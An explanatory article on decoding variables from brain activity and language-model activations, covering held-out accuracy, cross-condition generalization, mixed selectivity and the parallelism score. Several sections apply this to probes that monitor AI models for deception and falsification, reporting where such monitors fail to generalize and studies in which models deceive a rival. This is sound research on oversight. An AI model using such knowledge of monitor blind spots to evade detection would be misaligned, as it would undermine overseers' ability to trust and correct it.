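# Testing neural decoders across conditions, and what this teaches about probing AI models

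## Decoding a variable from neurons or from a language model

Neural decoding means predicting a variable, such as what an animal sees or which way it is about to reach, from a recording of its brain activity. A researcher fits a small statistical model, the decoder, to trials where the variable's value is known, then tests it on new trials. Machine-learning researchers do much the same with artificial neural networks and call the fitted model a probe. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) define a probe for both fields as a supervised model (one fitted to labelled examples) that maps a system's activity to features defined independently of that system.

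A decoder can do very well on the kinds of trial it was fitted on and fail on others. Over the past decade, neuroscientists have developed ways to test for this. The problem now matters for AI too, because people want to use probes to detect falsehood and deception in language models, in situations quite unlike those the probes were trained on.

Decoding began in neuroscience, where Ivanova and colleagues trace it to brain-imaging studies of the early 2000s. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes an early finding by James Haxby and colleagues that activity patterns in the visual pathway carried information about faces even after the researchers left out the small area that many took to be the brain's face module. For neural networks, Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed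 vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. By 2016 others were probing sentence representations, translation systems and image classifiers. The two fields then developed largely in parallel, and both faced the question of what a good score means.

### A trial as a point in space

The running example is an experiment from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020). On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images and nothing for the other two. The correct responses depended on which of two contexts was in force, and the context switched without a signal every 50 to 70 trials. A condition is one combination of the values of the task's variables, such as context 1, rewarded, button released.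 Four images in two contexts make eight conditions.

A population vector lists the number of spikes that each of N neurons fires in some time window of one trial. It is a point in a space with N axes, one per neuron. Because neurons are noisy, trials of the same condition give slightly different points, so each condition forms a cloud. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 414 neurons in one prefrontal area, but only a few at a time, so they assembled each population vector from separately recorded neurons, drawing a random trial of the same condition for each neuron. In brain imaging, the axes are voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner resolves, and the rest of the procedure is the same.

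A linear decoder cuts this space in two. It multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N > \theta$$

Points that satisfy the inequality get one label and the rest get the other. The points where the sum equals the threshold form the decision boundary, which is a line for two neurons, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. The weights form a vector perpendicular to this boundary, so researchers speak of a variable's "direction" in activity space and can compare two decoders by the angle between their weight vectors, as in the mouse study *Shifts in attention drive context-dependent subspace encoding in anterior cingulate cortex*.

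Such a simple decoder can be very accurate. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, a weighted sum of spike counts predicted, 200 milliseconds before movement began, whether a monkey would reach left or right. It was correct on 99% of forced-choice trials in one animal and 94% in the other. The decoder drew on most of the recorded neurons. This is typical, because single neurons often respond to several variables at once (mixed selectivity) and the information lies in the pattern across them.

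There are two reasons to use linear decoders, even though more flexible classifiers would often score higher. First, a weighted sum roughly models what a downstream neuron could extract from its inputs. The model is rough because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, much of the computation in dendrites is nonlinear, as are most of the steps from layer to layer in a language model. Second, a flexible enough classifier can compute the variable itself. For example, it could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognizes objects. Belinkov describes a check on this by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels. Nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on these as on the real labels, which suggests memorization. The gap tended to be much larger for linear probes.

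We can train a decoder of this kind on any division of the conditions into two groups, called a dichotomy. Eight conditions allow 35 dichotomies with four conditions on each side, because there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight and this counts each dichotomy twice. Context, reward and action are three of the 35. Most of the others don't correspond to any named variable, but a decoder may still succeed on them.

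### Held-out accuracy and its limit

A decoder with hundreds of adjustable weights can fit the noise in its training trials, so researchers usually test it on trials that were not used for training. Bernardi and colleagues kept only neurons with at least 15 usable trials in every condition, held back five trials per condition for testing, trained the decoder on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. The average score on the held-back trials is the held-out accuracy. If it is reliably above chance (50% for two equally common labels), the activity carries information that distinguishes the two groups.

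Every test trial comes from a condition that also supplied training trials. Held-out accuracy therefore measures how well the decoder handles variation between trials within those conditions, and doesn't show whether it would work in a new one.

Suppose a researcher trains a decoder to identify context from the spike counts of two neurons with little noise, using only rewarded trials, and then applies it to unrewarded trials. On rewarded trials, the average counts are (8, 4) in context 1 and (4, 4) in context 2. The second neuron's average is the same in both contexts, so the decoder puts all its weight on the first and labels a trial "context 1" when that neuron fires more than six spikes. Whether the decoder works on unrewarded trials depends on the first neuron's spike counts in those trials.

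| Arrangement | Context 1, unrewarded | Context 2, unrewarded | Accuracy on unrewarded trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 10) | (4, 10) | 100% |
| B | (12, 6) | (12, 12) | 50% |
| C | (5, 1) | (9, 9) | 0% |

In all three arrangements, a decoder trained on all four conditions would reach a held-out accuracy of about 100%. In A, the rule "first neuron above six" already separates the contexts without error. In B and C, the decoder would learn a different rule, "first neuron minus second neuron above two", which also makes no errors. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the three arrangements, although the decoder trained on rewarded trials carries over perfectly in A, is useless in B and is wrong every time in C.

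Real recordings show the same split. Bernardi and colleagues could decode context with about 0.9 accuracy from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex just after the image appeared, and about equally well from the anterior cingulate cortex in the period before the image appeared. They also measured decoders' accuracy on conditions left out of training, which they named cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). It was still about 0.8 in the cingulate but at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

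### The same procedure in a language model

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding its result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position has its own stream, and the attention parts of the layers copy information from one position to another, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt.

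To probe such a model, a researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs many labelled texts through the model and saves the vector found at that spot for each of them. One text plays the part of a trial and the saved vector plays the part of the population vector. The model itself stays as it was; only the probe's weights change during training. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, for instance, fits a logistic regression (a linear decoder that turns its weighted sum into a probability) at each layer, at the final position of the prompt, where the model's prediction of the next token is its answer. Other designs combine positions. The simplest probe in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, computes the weighted sum at every token and averages, so that a text of n tokens with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets the score

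$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

up to a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the developer can step in before the model carries on.

Papers on probes usually report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones, as in arrangement C, where the AUROC on unrewarded trials would be close to zero. A reversed probe still carries information, since flipping the sign of its scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but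 the person using it has to know that it is reversed.

AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it requires no choice of threshold, but it somewhat overstates how well they would work as monitors. A working monitor needs a threshold, usually a strict one, because most of its inputs are innocent. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

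### Why a probe must work where nobody has labelled anything

AI systems increasingly act on their own over long tasks, and the people responsible for them need some way to tell what they are doing. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Probes are attractive partly because they require little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a weighted sum. Google has already deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes could also detect deception that a reader of the text would miss, because a model's activations may encode the truth, or some sign that the answer is deceptive, even when the answer is false. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, call linear probes promising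 for this purpose, but also note that they raise false alarms on honest responses and tend to pick up spurious correlations.

Labelled examples of deception are hard to get because someone has to know that the model is deceiving, and a monitor is most valuable where nobody knows. Researchers therefore train probes on substitutes, such as models instructed to lie or conversations that another model was asked to write. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, observes that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts that people most want to monitor. A probe trained on substitutes is useful only if it generalizes, and it may not. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

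How well a probe works on new kinds of data also depends on the concept it detects. Checkervarty compared probes for whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. When trained and tested on the same kind of conversation, all three reached an AUROC of about 0.98. When trained on one kind of real conversation and tested on the others, they scored 0.87 for high stakes, 0.75 for harm and 0.59 for instruction-following. The instruction-following score is not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing, a drop that could not have been predicted from the probe's original 0.98.

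In an even clearer case from Jayabahu, a model receives a secret bit and is told to report it truthfully to an ally and to deceive a rival. Jayabahu trained two probes for the true value of the bit, using only conversations with allies and a slightly different system prompt for each probe. Both probes were right every time on held-out ally conversations under one of those prompts. On the same set of rival conversations, however, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. This is the difference between arrangements A and C, in a single language model with fixed weights.

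### Decodable, general, used

Whether a variable is decodable, whether its decoder generalizes, and whether the system uses it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A variable is decodable if a decoder beats chance on new trials from the conditions it was trained on. The decoder generalizes if it works in other conditions. In Bernardi and colleagues' data, decoders that generalized well always had good held-out accuracy, but good held-out accuracy often came without good generalization. Neither measure shows whether the system itself uses what the decoder reads.

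Ritchie and colleagues use this last point to argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that decodable information is strong evidence of what the brain represents. Their best example is the primary visual cortex, where neurons sensitive to the orientation of an edge sit in columns a millimetre or two across. Scanner voxels are generally coarser, yet decoders recover orientation from them. Possible explanations include chance imbalances in how voxels sample the columns and large-scale biases in the map of the visual field, and it is unclear which of these the decoders exploit. So even though this area certainly represents orientation, the decoder may be relying on something else. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which treats probes and brain decoders as one tool, quotes Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas: "Decoding reveals the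 products, not the process of brain computation".

As with neurons, a probe may decode a variable that the network does not use, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished and the model's own task plays no part in that training. Experiments that alter the activations have had mixed results. Belinkov reports one in which adjusting a probed feature improved a language model's subject–verb agreement, and another in which removing easily decoded grammatical properties did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much.

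A deception monitor may not need an answer to the third question. Ritchie and colleagues mention brain–machine interfaces, which decode activity to move a cursor or a prosthetic limb. The engineers who build them make no claim about how the brain works; the limb only has to go where the patient wants. Similarly, a monitor only has to give correct scores in new situations, whatever the model does with the variable. But it is hard to know beforehand that the scores will be correct. If the model doesn't use the feature behind the score, that feature could stop tracking the model's behavior in a new setting, and nobody could tell from the model's outputs.

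## Theory: how the arrangement of activity limits a linear decoder

A linear decoder's boundary is flat, so it can separate two groups of conditions only if a flat boundary fits between their clouds of points. Where the clouds lie depends on how each neuron combines the task's variables. From the arrangement alone, we can work out which variables a linear decoder can read and which it will still read correctly in new conditions.

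### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, sort neurons by how they respond to variables that are statistically independent of each other. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to several, and its firing rate is a weighted sum of the separate responses. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity also responds to several variables, but no weighted sum reproduces its firing rate. Here are invented spike counts for one neuron of each kind:

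| Neuron | Context 1, rewarded | Context 1, unrewarded | Context 2, rewarded | Context 2, unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Linear mixed | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Comparing the effect of context on rewarded and unrewarded trials distinguishes the two mixed neurons. Context changes the linear neuron's response by four spikes on both types of trial. It changes the nonlinear neuron's response by seven spikes on rewarded trials and not at all on unrewarded ones, so context and reward interact in that neuron. To test for such an interaction in real neurons, researchers fit a regression with and without an interaction term, as in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*.

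The same simple circuit can produce both kinds of mixing. Tye and colleagues describe a neuron that receives one current from cells that signal the context and another from cells that signal the cue. The neuron starts to fire when the total current passes a threshold, and above that threshold its rate rises in proportion to the current. If either current alone can make it fire, its rate is roughly the sum of its responses to the context and the cue. The neuron signals the combination of context and cue if it needs both currents to reach the threshold.

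### The exclusive-or problem

In the button task of Bernardi and colleagues, the correct action for every image changed when the context switched. For example, in context 1 the monkey had to release the button for a first image and hold it for a second, and in context 2 it had to do the reverse. The correct action was therefore an exclusive-or (XOR) of image and context, because "hold" was correct when exactly one of the statements "this is the second image" and "this is context 2" was true.

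A linear decoder cannot solve this problem from pure and linear mixed neurons. Each such neuron's rate is an image part plus a context part, so any weighted sum S of their rates also has this form. It follows that

$$S(1,1) + S(2,2) = S(1,2) + S(2,1)$$

where the first number is the image and the second the context. The decoder would need both terms on one side to be above its threshold θ and both terms on the other side to be below it. One side would then add up to more than 2θ and the other to less, which contradicts the equation. More neurons of these two kinds don't help, however many there are.

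Adding one nonlinear neuron fixes this. Let x be 1 for the second image and 0 for the first, let y be 1 in context 2 and 0 in context 1, and suppose one neuron signals x and another signals y. The added neuron fires only when both are 1, at rate xy. The weighted sum x + y − 2xy is then 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a linear decoder with a threshold of one half solves the problem.

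*Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) describes the same thing geometrically. If three neurons all respond additively, the four conditions lie on a plane, with the conditions that need the same answer at opposite corners of a parallelogram, so no flat boundary can separate one pair from the other. When one of the neurons mixes nonlinearly, the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any group of corners from the rest. The image and the context are fully decodable even when all three neurons are additive, and the nonlinear neuron is needed only to read out their combination.

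### Dimensionality and the number of possible readouts

The embedding dimensionality of an arrangement is the smallest number of axes needed to give the positions of all the conditions' average points. Four points at the corners of a square have an embedding dimensionality of two, and four at the corners of a tetrahedron have three. A curved sheet has a lower intrinsic dimensionality of two, because two coordinates locate any point on it even if the sheet bends through three or more dimensions.

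To count readouts, we follow Fusi and colleagues and add one to the arrangement's dimension for its offset from the origin. We call the result d, so the plane has d = 3 and the tetrahedron d = 4. In an arrangement with a given d, we can always pick d conditions whose points are independent, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space through the others. A linear decoder can give these points any of the 2<sup>d</sup> possible patterns of yes and no answers, so it can carry out at least 2<sup>d</sup> different classifications. Each added dimension doubles this minimum. With enough neurons, d can be as large as the number of conditions, and then the decoder can carry out every possible classification.

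The guaranteed number of classifications is a minimum. For four conditions at the corners of a square, the guaranteed number is 8 out of 16, but a linear decoder can carry out 14. The two exceptions are exclusive-or and its version with the answers swapped.

The gap in dimensionality between pure and nonlinear selectivity widens quickly as tasks grow. With n variables of k values each, there are k<sup>n</sup> conditions. Neurons that encode a single variable can spread its k values over at most k − 1 dimensions, so a population of pure neurons has at most n(k − 1) + 1 dimensions, counting the offset. Fusi and colleagues give the slightly looser bound nk − 1. Linear mixed neurons don't raise this limit, because their rates are weighted sums of the same responses. For three variables with four values each, there are 64 conditions but the limit is 10 dimensions. Ten dimensions guarantee 1,024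 classifications, while all 64 would guarantee about 18 billion billion.

In the button task, context, reward and action each take two values, which gives eight conditions. If all neurons responded additively, these conditions would sit at the corners of a box with d = 4. A linear decoder could then separate only 7 of the 35 balanced dichotomies without error: the three named variables, and four others that each group a corner with its three neighbours. With d = 8, it could separate all 35.

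High dimensionality requires nonlinear neurons that differ from each other, because a hundred copies of one nonlinear neuron add only one dimension. Random connections are an easy way to get this diversity. Tye and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt, whose original perceptron, an early learning network, randomly connected a middle layer of neurons to the inputs. Nonlinear mixing may have a further use, since *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* links it to the reliability and efficiency of neural codes.

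Noise makes dimensionality hard to measure because it pushes points off their plane, so a decoder may solve the exclusive-or by luck on a particular set of trials. Fusi and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the classifications that still work on new trials. The base-2 logarithm of this count estimates d, but only roughly when there are few conditions. For the square, log<sub>2</sub> 14 is 3.8, which is closer to the tetrahedron's 4 than to the correct 3.

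### Four arrangements of the same conditions

The number of possible readouts measures how flexible a representation is but not whether a readout will work in new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues examine both properties by comparing four arrangements of four conditions, which combine two contexts with reward and no reward. Of the two images used, one is rewarded only in context 1 and the other only in context 2, so the exclusive-or of context and reward identifies which image the monkey saw. Four conditions allow three balanced dichotomies: context, reward and image. The shattering dimensionality (SD) is the average held-out accuracy over all balanced dichotomies, not a number of axes as its name suggests.

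In a random arrangement, each neuron's average rate in one condition is unrelated to its rate in the others. With enough neurons and little noise, a decoder can separate any two conditions from the other two, so SD is at its maximum of 1. But a context decoder trained on rewarded trials does not reliably work on unrewarded ones. Its boundary lies between the two rewarded points, whose positions carry no information about where the unrewarded points are, so each unrewarded point is equally likely to fall on either side.

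In a clustered arrangement, the two conditions of context 1 share one location and the two conditions of context 2 share another. A linear decoder can read out context and generalizes perfectly between rewarded and unrewarded trials, because both produce the same activity within a context. For the same reason, nothing else is decodable. With little noise, SD is about 0.67, the average of one perfect score and two chance scores.

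In a square arrangement (which Bernardi and colleagues also call factorized or disentangled), context varies along one side and reward along the other. Going from context 2 to context 1 shifts the activity by the same amount in the same direction whether or not there is a reward, so a context decoder trained on rewarded trials also works on unrewarded trials. Reward generalizes across contexts in the same way. The image isn't linearly decodable, which leaves SD at 0.83. Pure neurons produce a square or rectangle whose sides run along the neurons' own axes, while linear mixed neurons can produce the same shape at an angle. A linear decoder works equally well on both, so variables can generalize even if no neuron specializes in one. Word embeddings have a similar geometry, in which the step from "queen" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "man".

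The last arrangement is a distorted square, with its corners pushed off the plane. Pushing them far enough makes the image decodable and raises SD to its maximum. The steps between contexts are no longer exactly parallel, but decoders for context and reward still generalize as long as the steps are nearly parallel.

### A worked example

How large a distortion can the square take before its decoders stop generalizing? Let context c and reward v each be +1 or −1, and place the average activity of condition (c, v) at

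$$(a\,c,\; b\,v,\; g\,c\,v)$$

The axes are directions in activity space and needn't be single neurons. The first encodes context, the second reward, and the third their product, which is the exclusive-or, so g sets the strength of the nonlinear mixing. A square has a = b and g = 0, and clusters by context have b = g = 0. A random arrangement of many neurons has a, b and g nearly equal, because unrelated patterns across many neurons are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so the four points are about equally far apart.

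Suppose the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction) with standard deviation s, and we train a context decoder on rewarded trials only (v = +1). The two averages are (a, b, g) in context 1 and (−a, b, −g) in context 2. Because the noise is isotropic, the best boundary is halfway between these averages and perpendicular to the line that joins them. The decoder therefore has weights proportional to (a, 0, g) and a threshold of zero.

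Now test it on unrewarded trials (v = −1), where the averages are (a, −b, −g) and (−a, −b, g). The decoder's average score is a² − g² in context 1 and −(a² − g²) in context 2. The noise in the score has standard deviation s√(a² + g²). The decoder is right when the noise doesn't push the score across zero, so its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2-g^2}{s\sqrt{a^2+g^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training on unrewarded trials and testing on rewarded ones gives the same result. For reward decoders tested across contexts, b takes the place of a.

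A context decoder trained on all four conditions uses only the first axis, since the third points the opposite way when there is no reward. Its accuracy is Φ(a/s), whatever g is. The exclusive-or decoder uses only the third axis and has accuracy Φ(g/s). With a = b = 1 and s = 0.5, the accuracies are:

| g | Context, trained and tested on all conditions | Context, trained and tested at v = +1 | Context, trained at v = +1, tested at v = −1 | Exclusive-or, trained and tested on all conditions |
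|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.08 | 0.999 |

As with the two-neuron arrangements in the previous section, ordinary held-out accuracy is the same in every row, but generalization ranges from nearly perfect to reversed. Held-out accuracy on rewarded trials alone is misleading because it rises as generalization gets worse. A researcher who used it to choose among these four representations would pick the one in which the decoder reverses.

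This happens because c and c·v are the same on every rewarded trial, so the first and third axes both separate the contexts. The decoder uses both in proportion to their strength, and nothing in the training trials shows that the third axis will flip on unrewarded trials. Adding some unrewarded trials to the training set would help, but adding more rewarded ones wouldn't.

The formula also shows why researchers care about parallel directions. The direction that separates the contexts is (a, 0, g) on rewarded trials and (a, 0, −g) on unrewarded ones, and the cosine of the angle between these two directions is (a² − g²)/(a² + g²). The number inside Φ is this cosine times √(a² + g²)/s, which measures how well the decoder separates its own training conditions. In the four rows of the table, the cosine is 1, 0.6, 0 and −0.38. The next section explains the parallelism score, which is built from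 cosines like these.

### Flexibility against generalization

Nonlinear mixing makes more readouts possible but tends to make each one generalize less well. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* models the two extremes: random mixed selectivity, which discriminates well but generalizes poorly, and minimal selectivity, which does the reverse. Tye and colleagues say that flexibility comes with an inability to use the regularities of the world in novel situations. This is true of random arrangements, but the worked example suggests it is too strong a claim for moderate mixing.

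When g = 0.5, the context decoder still generalizes with 0.91 accuracy, and the exclusive-or, which was at chance without mixing, is decodable with 0.84 accuracy. SD rises from 0.82 to 0.93. For small g, the number inside Φ is about (a/s)(1 − 1.5g²/a²) for generalization and g/s for the exclusive-or. The loss in generalization therefore grows with g², while the gain for the exclusive-or grows with g, so a little mixing helps the exclusive-or more than it hurts generalization. The two accuracies meet at g ≈ 0.58, where both are 0.88.

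Less noise improves the compromise further. At g = 0.5, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the context decoder's generalization accuracy to 0.996 and the exclusive-or decoder's accuracy to 0.98. With no noise, both decoders could be perfect for any g between 0 and a. So in this example the trade-off comes from noise, and it becomes unavoidable only once g reaches a. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues likewise found a surprisingly wide range of distortions that keep both generalization and SD high.

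Low dimensionality is sometimes better. Fusi and colleagues imagine two neurons, one for sounds from the left and one for sounds from the right, and a decoder that identifies the louder sound. The noise is strongest in the direction where both neurons' rates rise and fall together, which is irrelevant to the task. A decoder trained on just six noisy trials may draw a badly tilted boundary. If it is trained only on the difference between the two rates, it can find a good boundary from the same six trials. This works because the task depends on one known variable. A population that serves many tasks can't discard the other dimensions so easily.

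How sparsely neurons fire also affects the balance, and some overlap between their firing patterns helps. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* discusses the part of the fly brain that learns odors, where about 2,000 cells encode them. If each odor activated a single cell, the fly could tell odors apart, but it could encode only 2,000 of them and would miss an odor whenever its cell failed to fire. What it learned about one odor also would not carry over to similar mixtures.

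The best level of activity depends on the task. In the hippocampus model in *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations*, performance initially peaked with about 10–15% of cells active, similar to what Omri Barak and colleagues had found in a related model. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* finds that sparse activity suits tasks in which similar inputs need very different outputs, such as random categories, while denser activity suits smoother tasks. It concludes that dimensionality alone does not determine how well a network learns.

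### Parallel directions that still fail

Bernardi and colleagues point out that a variable's decoder can fail in new conditions even when the variable's directions are perfectly parallel, if the conditions form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle. Suppose that the averages on rewarded trials are (2, 1) in context 1 and (0, 1) in context 2, and that on unrewarded trials they are (0, −1) and (−2, −1). The step between contexts is the same in both cases. A decoder trained on rewarded trials learns to label a trial "context 1" when the first coordinate is above 1. On unrewarded trials the first coordinate averages 0 or −2, so with little noise the decoder labels every trial "context 2" and has an accuracy of 50%.

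Its AUROC on the unrewarded trials would still be nearly perfect, though, because it scores context 1 higher than context 2 there too. Only the threshold is wrong, and a handful of labelled unrewarded trials would be enough to fix it. By contrast, a decoder at chance because g = a has an AUROC of 0.5, so changing its threshold would not help.

In a trapezoid, the context directions are again parallel, but the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, so noise makes them harder to tell apart. If the rewarded averages are 4 units apart and the unrewarded ones only 0.4, then noise with s = 0.5 limits accuracy on unrewarded trials to 0.66 even with the ideal threshold. Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others can also tilt the decoder away from the line between the training averages.

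Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, work out the effect of noise shape for decoders trained on very few examples. The different images of one concept, such as a kind of flower, produce a cloud of activity, which their theory treats as a high-dimensional ellipsoid. The decoder averages m training examples of each of two concepts, a and b, and assigns a new image to the nearer average. This is the same boundary as in the worked example. The error on images of concept a is 1 − Φ(SNR<sub>a</sub>), where the signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

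$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\Delta^2+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m}{\sqrt{1/(mD_a)+O_b/m+O_a}}$$

Here R<sub>a</sub> and R<sub>b</sub> measure the sizes of the two clouds, and Δ is the distance between their centers in units of R<sub>a</sub>. D<sub>a</sub> is the effective number of dimensions over which cloud a spreads. O<sub>a</sub> and O<sub>b</sub> measure how much each cloud spreads along the line between the centers.

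If cloud a is much larger than cloud b, the second term in the formula's numerator is negative and can push accuracy below chance. For example, a decoder trained on one example of each flower recognized 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. More examples shrink this bias toward zero, because the term is divided by m. They don't remove O<sub>a</sub>, so if the cloud spreads toward the other concept, a decoder of this kind keeps making errors even with unlimited examples.

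Spreading the activity for one concept over more dimensions helps a few-shot decoder, because random differences between examples tend to average out. This is compatible with the advantage of low-dimensional arrangements. D<sub>a</sub> describes the spread within one concept, while d describes how the averages of different conditions lie relative to each other, so a representation can have a large D<sub>a</sub> and a small d at once.

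The theory predicts real errors well. Sorscher and colleagues tested it on 1,000 visual concepts that an image-recognition network had not seen in training. Decoders averaged 92.0% accuracy with one example of each concept and 98.6% with five, and the formula closely matched the errors on individual pairs of concepts. It also worked for 168 neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, where five examples gave 84% accuracy. The term that matters most varies between systems. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that differences in accuracy across the human visual cortex came from the distance between centers, while in most layers of artificial networks they came from the number of dimensions.

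The formula assumes that training and test examples come from the same clouds, but a new condition can break this assumption. In the parallelogram, reward shifts the activity partly along the direction that separates the contexts, much like the spread that O<sub>a</sub> measures. If the training set had included unrewarded trials, the shift would have shown up as extra spread, and a decoder could have adjusted its weights. With rewarded trials alone, reward doesn't vary, so no statistic of the training data can reveal the shift.

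## Measuring generalization across conditions and setting the chance level

Researchers test whether a decoder generalizes by training it on some conditions and testing it on others. Bernardi and colleagues turned this into a fixed procedure, cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), and added a faster geometric measure, the parallelism score. Both measures depend on which conditions the researcher compares and need a suitable chance level.

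### Computing CCGP

For the eight conditions of the button task, the procedure is:

1. Collect the trials of each condition. Bernardi and colleagues kept neurons with at least ten usable trials in every condition and rescaled each neuron's spike counts to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. List the balanced dichotomies. Put condition 1 on one side and choose three of the other seven to join it. This gives all 35 without counting any twice.
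3. Pick a dichotomy and leave out one condition from each side. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to do this.
4. Train a linear decoder to separate the three remaining conditions on one side from the three on the other.
5. Measure its accuracy on trials from the two left-out conditions.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for all 16 splits. The average accuracy is the CCGP of this dichotomy.
7. Do the same for the other 34 dichotomies, which makes 560 decoders in all.

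Ordinary cross-validation leaves out trials instead of conditions, so the decoder only has to cope with noise. In CCGP, it also has to correctly classify a condition it has never seen. The monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times, but Bernardi and colleagues assume that conditions new to the decoder are a good proxy for truly novel situations, at least if these are not too unlike familiar ones.

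The free Python package Decodanda runs the whole analysis. When it decodes one variable, it also balances the others. Suppose a trained animal usually goes left for stimulus A and right for stimulus B. A brain area that encodes only the stimulus would then seem to encode the action too. To prevent this, Decodanda trains its action decoder on equal numbers of A and B trials for each action, which is possible only if the animal sometimes goes right for A and left for B.

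Researchers who probe language models can leave out whole topics in the same way. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained probes to recognize politically sensitive prompts from five categories and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy on the training prompts was 100% for every topic at every layer, but a linear decoder can fit almost any labels when it has only 40 to 46 examples in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. On left-out categories, accuracy was still 100% for three models but 93.8% for a DeepSeek model and 94.8% for GLM-4. Each test used only two to eight examples, so one mistake could lower a probe's accuracy on a category by up to 50 percentage points.

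### The parallelism score

The parallelism score (PS) describes the arrangement of the conditions without training any decoder. Pair each condition on the positive side of a dichotomy with a different condition on the negative side. If the average activity in pair i is f(p<sub>i</sub>) on the positive side and f(n<sub>i</sub>) on the negative side, the unit vector between them is

$$v_i=\frac{f(p_i)-f(n_i)}{\lVert f(p_i)-f(n_i)\rVert}$$

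With isotropic noise, this is the direction that a decoder trained on pair i alone would use. Eight conditions give four such vectors and six angles between them. The score for this pairing is the average cosine of the six angles. There are 24 ways to pair up the two sides, and the PS is the highest score among them:

$$\mathrm{PS}=\max_{\text{pairings}}\ \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j} v_i\cdot v_j$$

Bernardi and colleagues take the maximum so that they don't have to assume which conditions belong together. When the variable being decoded is context, for example, one could pair conditions that share an image or conditions that share a reward, and neither choice is obviously right. The calculation is fast for eight conditions but soon becomes unwieldy with more, since sixteen conditions have 6,435 balanced dichotomies, each with 40,320 pairings.

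A high PS usually goes with a high CCGP but doesn't guarantee it. The PS depends only on the directions of the steps between averages, not on their lengths, the positions of the pairs relative to each other, or the shape of the noise. In the trapezoid and the parallelogram of the previous section, context has a PS of 1, yet decoders trained on rewarded trials had accuracies of only 0.66 and 0.50 on unrewarded ones. The PS for reward is also 1 in the parallelogram, so high scores for several variables don't help if their directions aren't at right angles.

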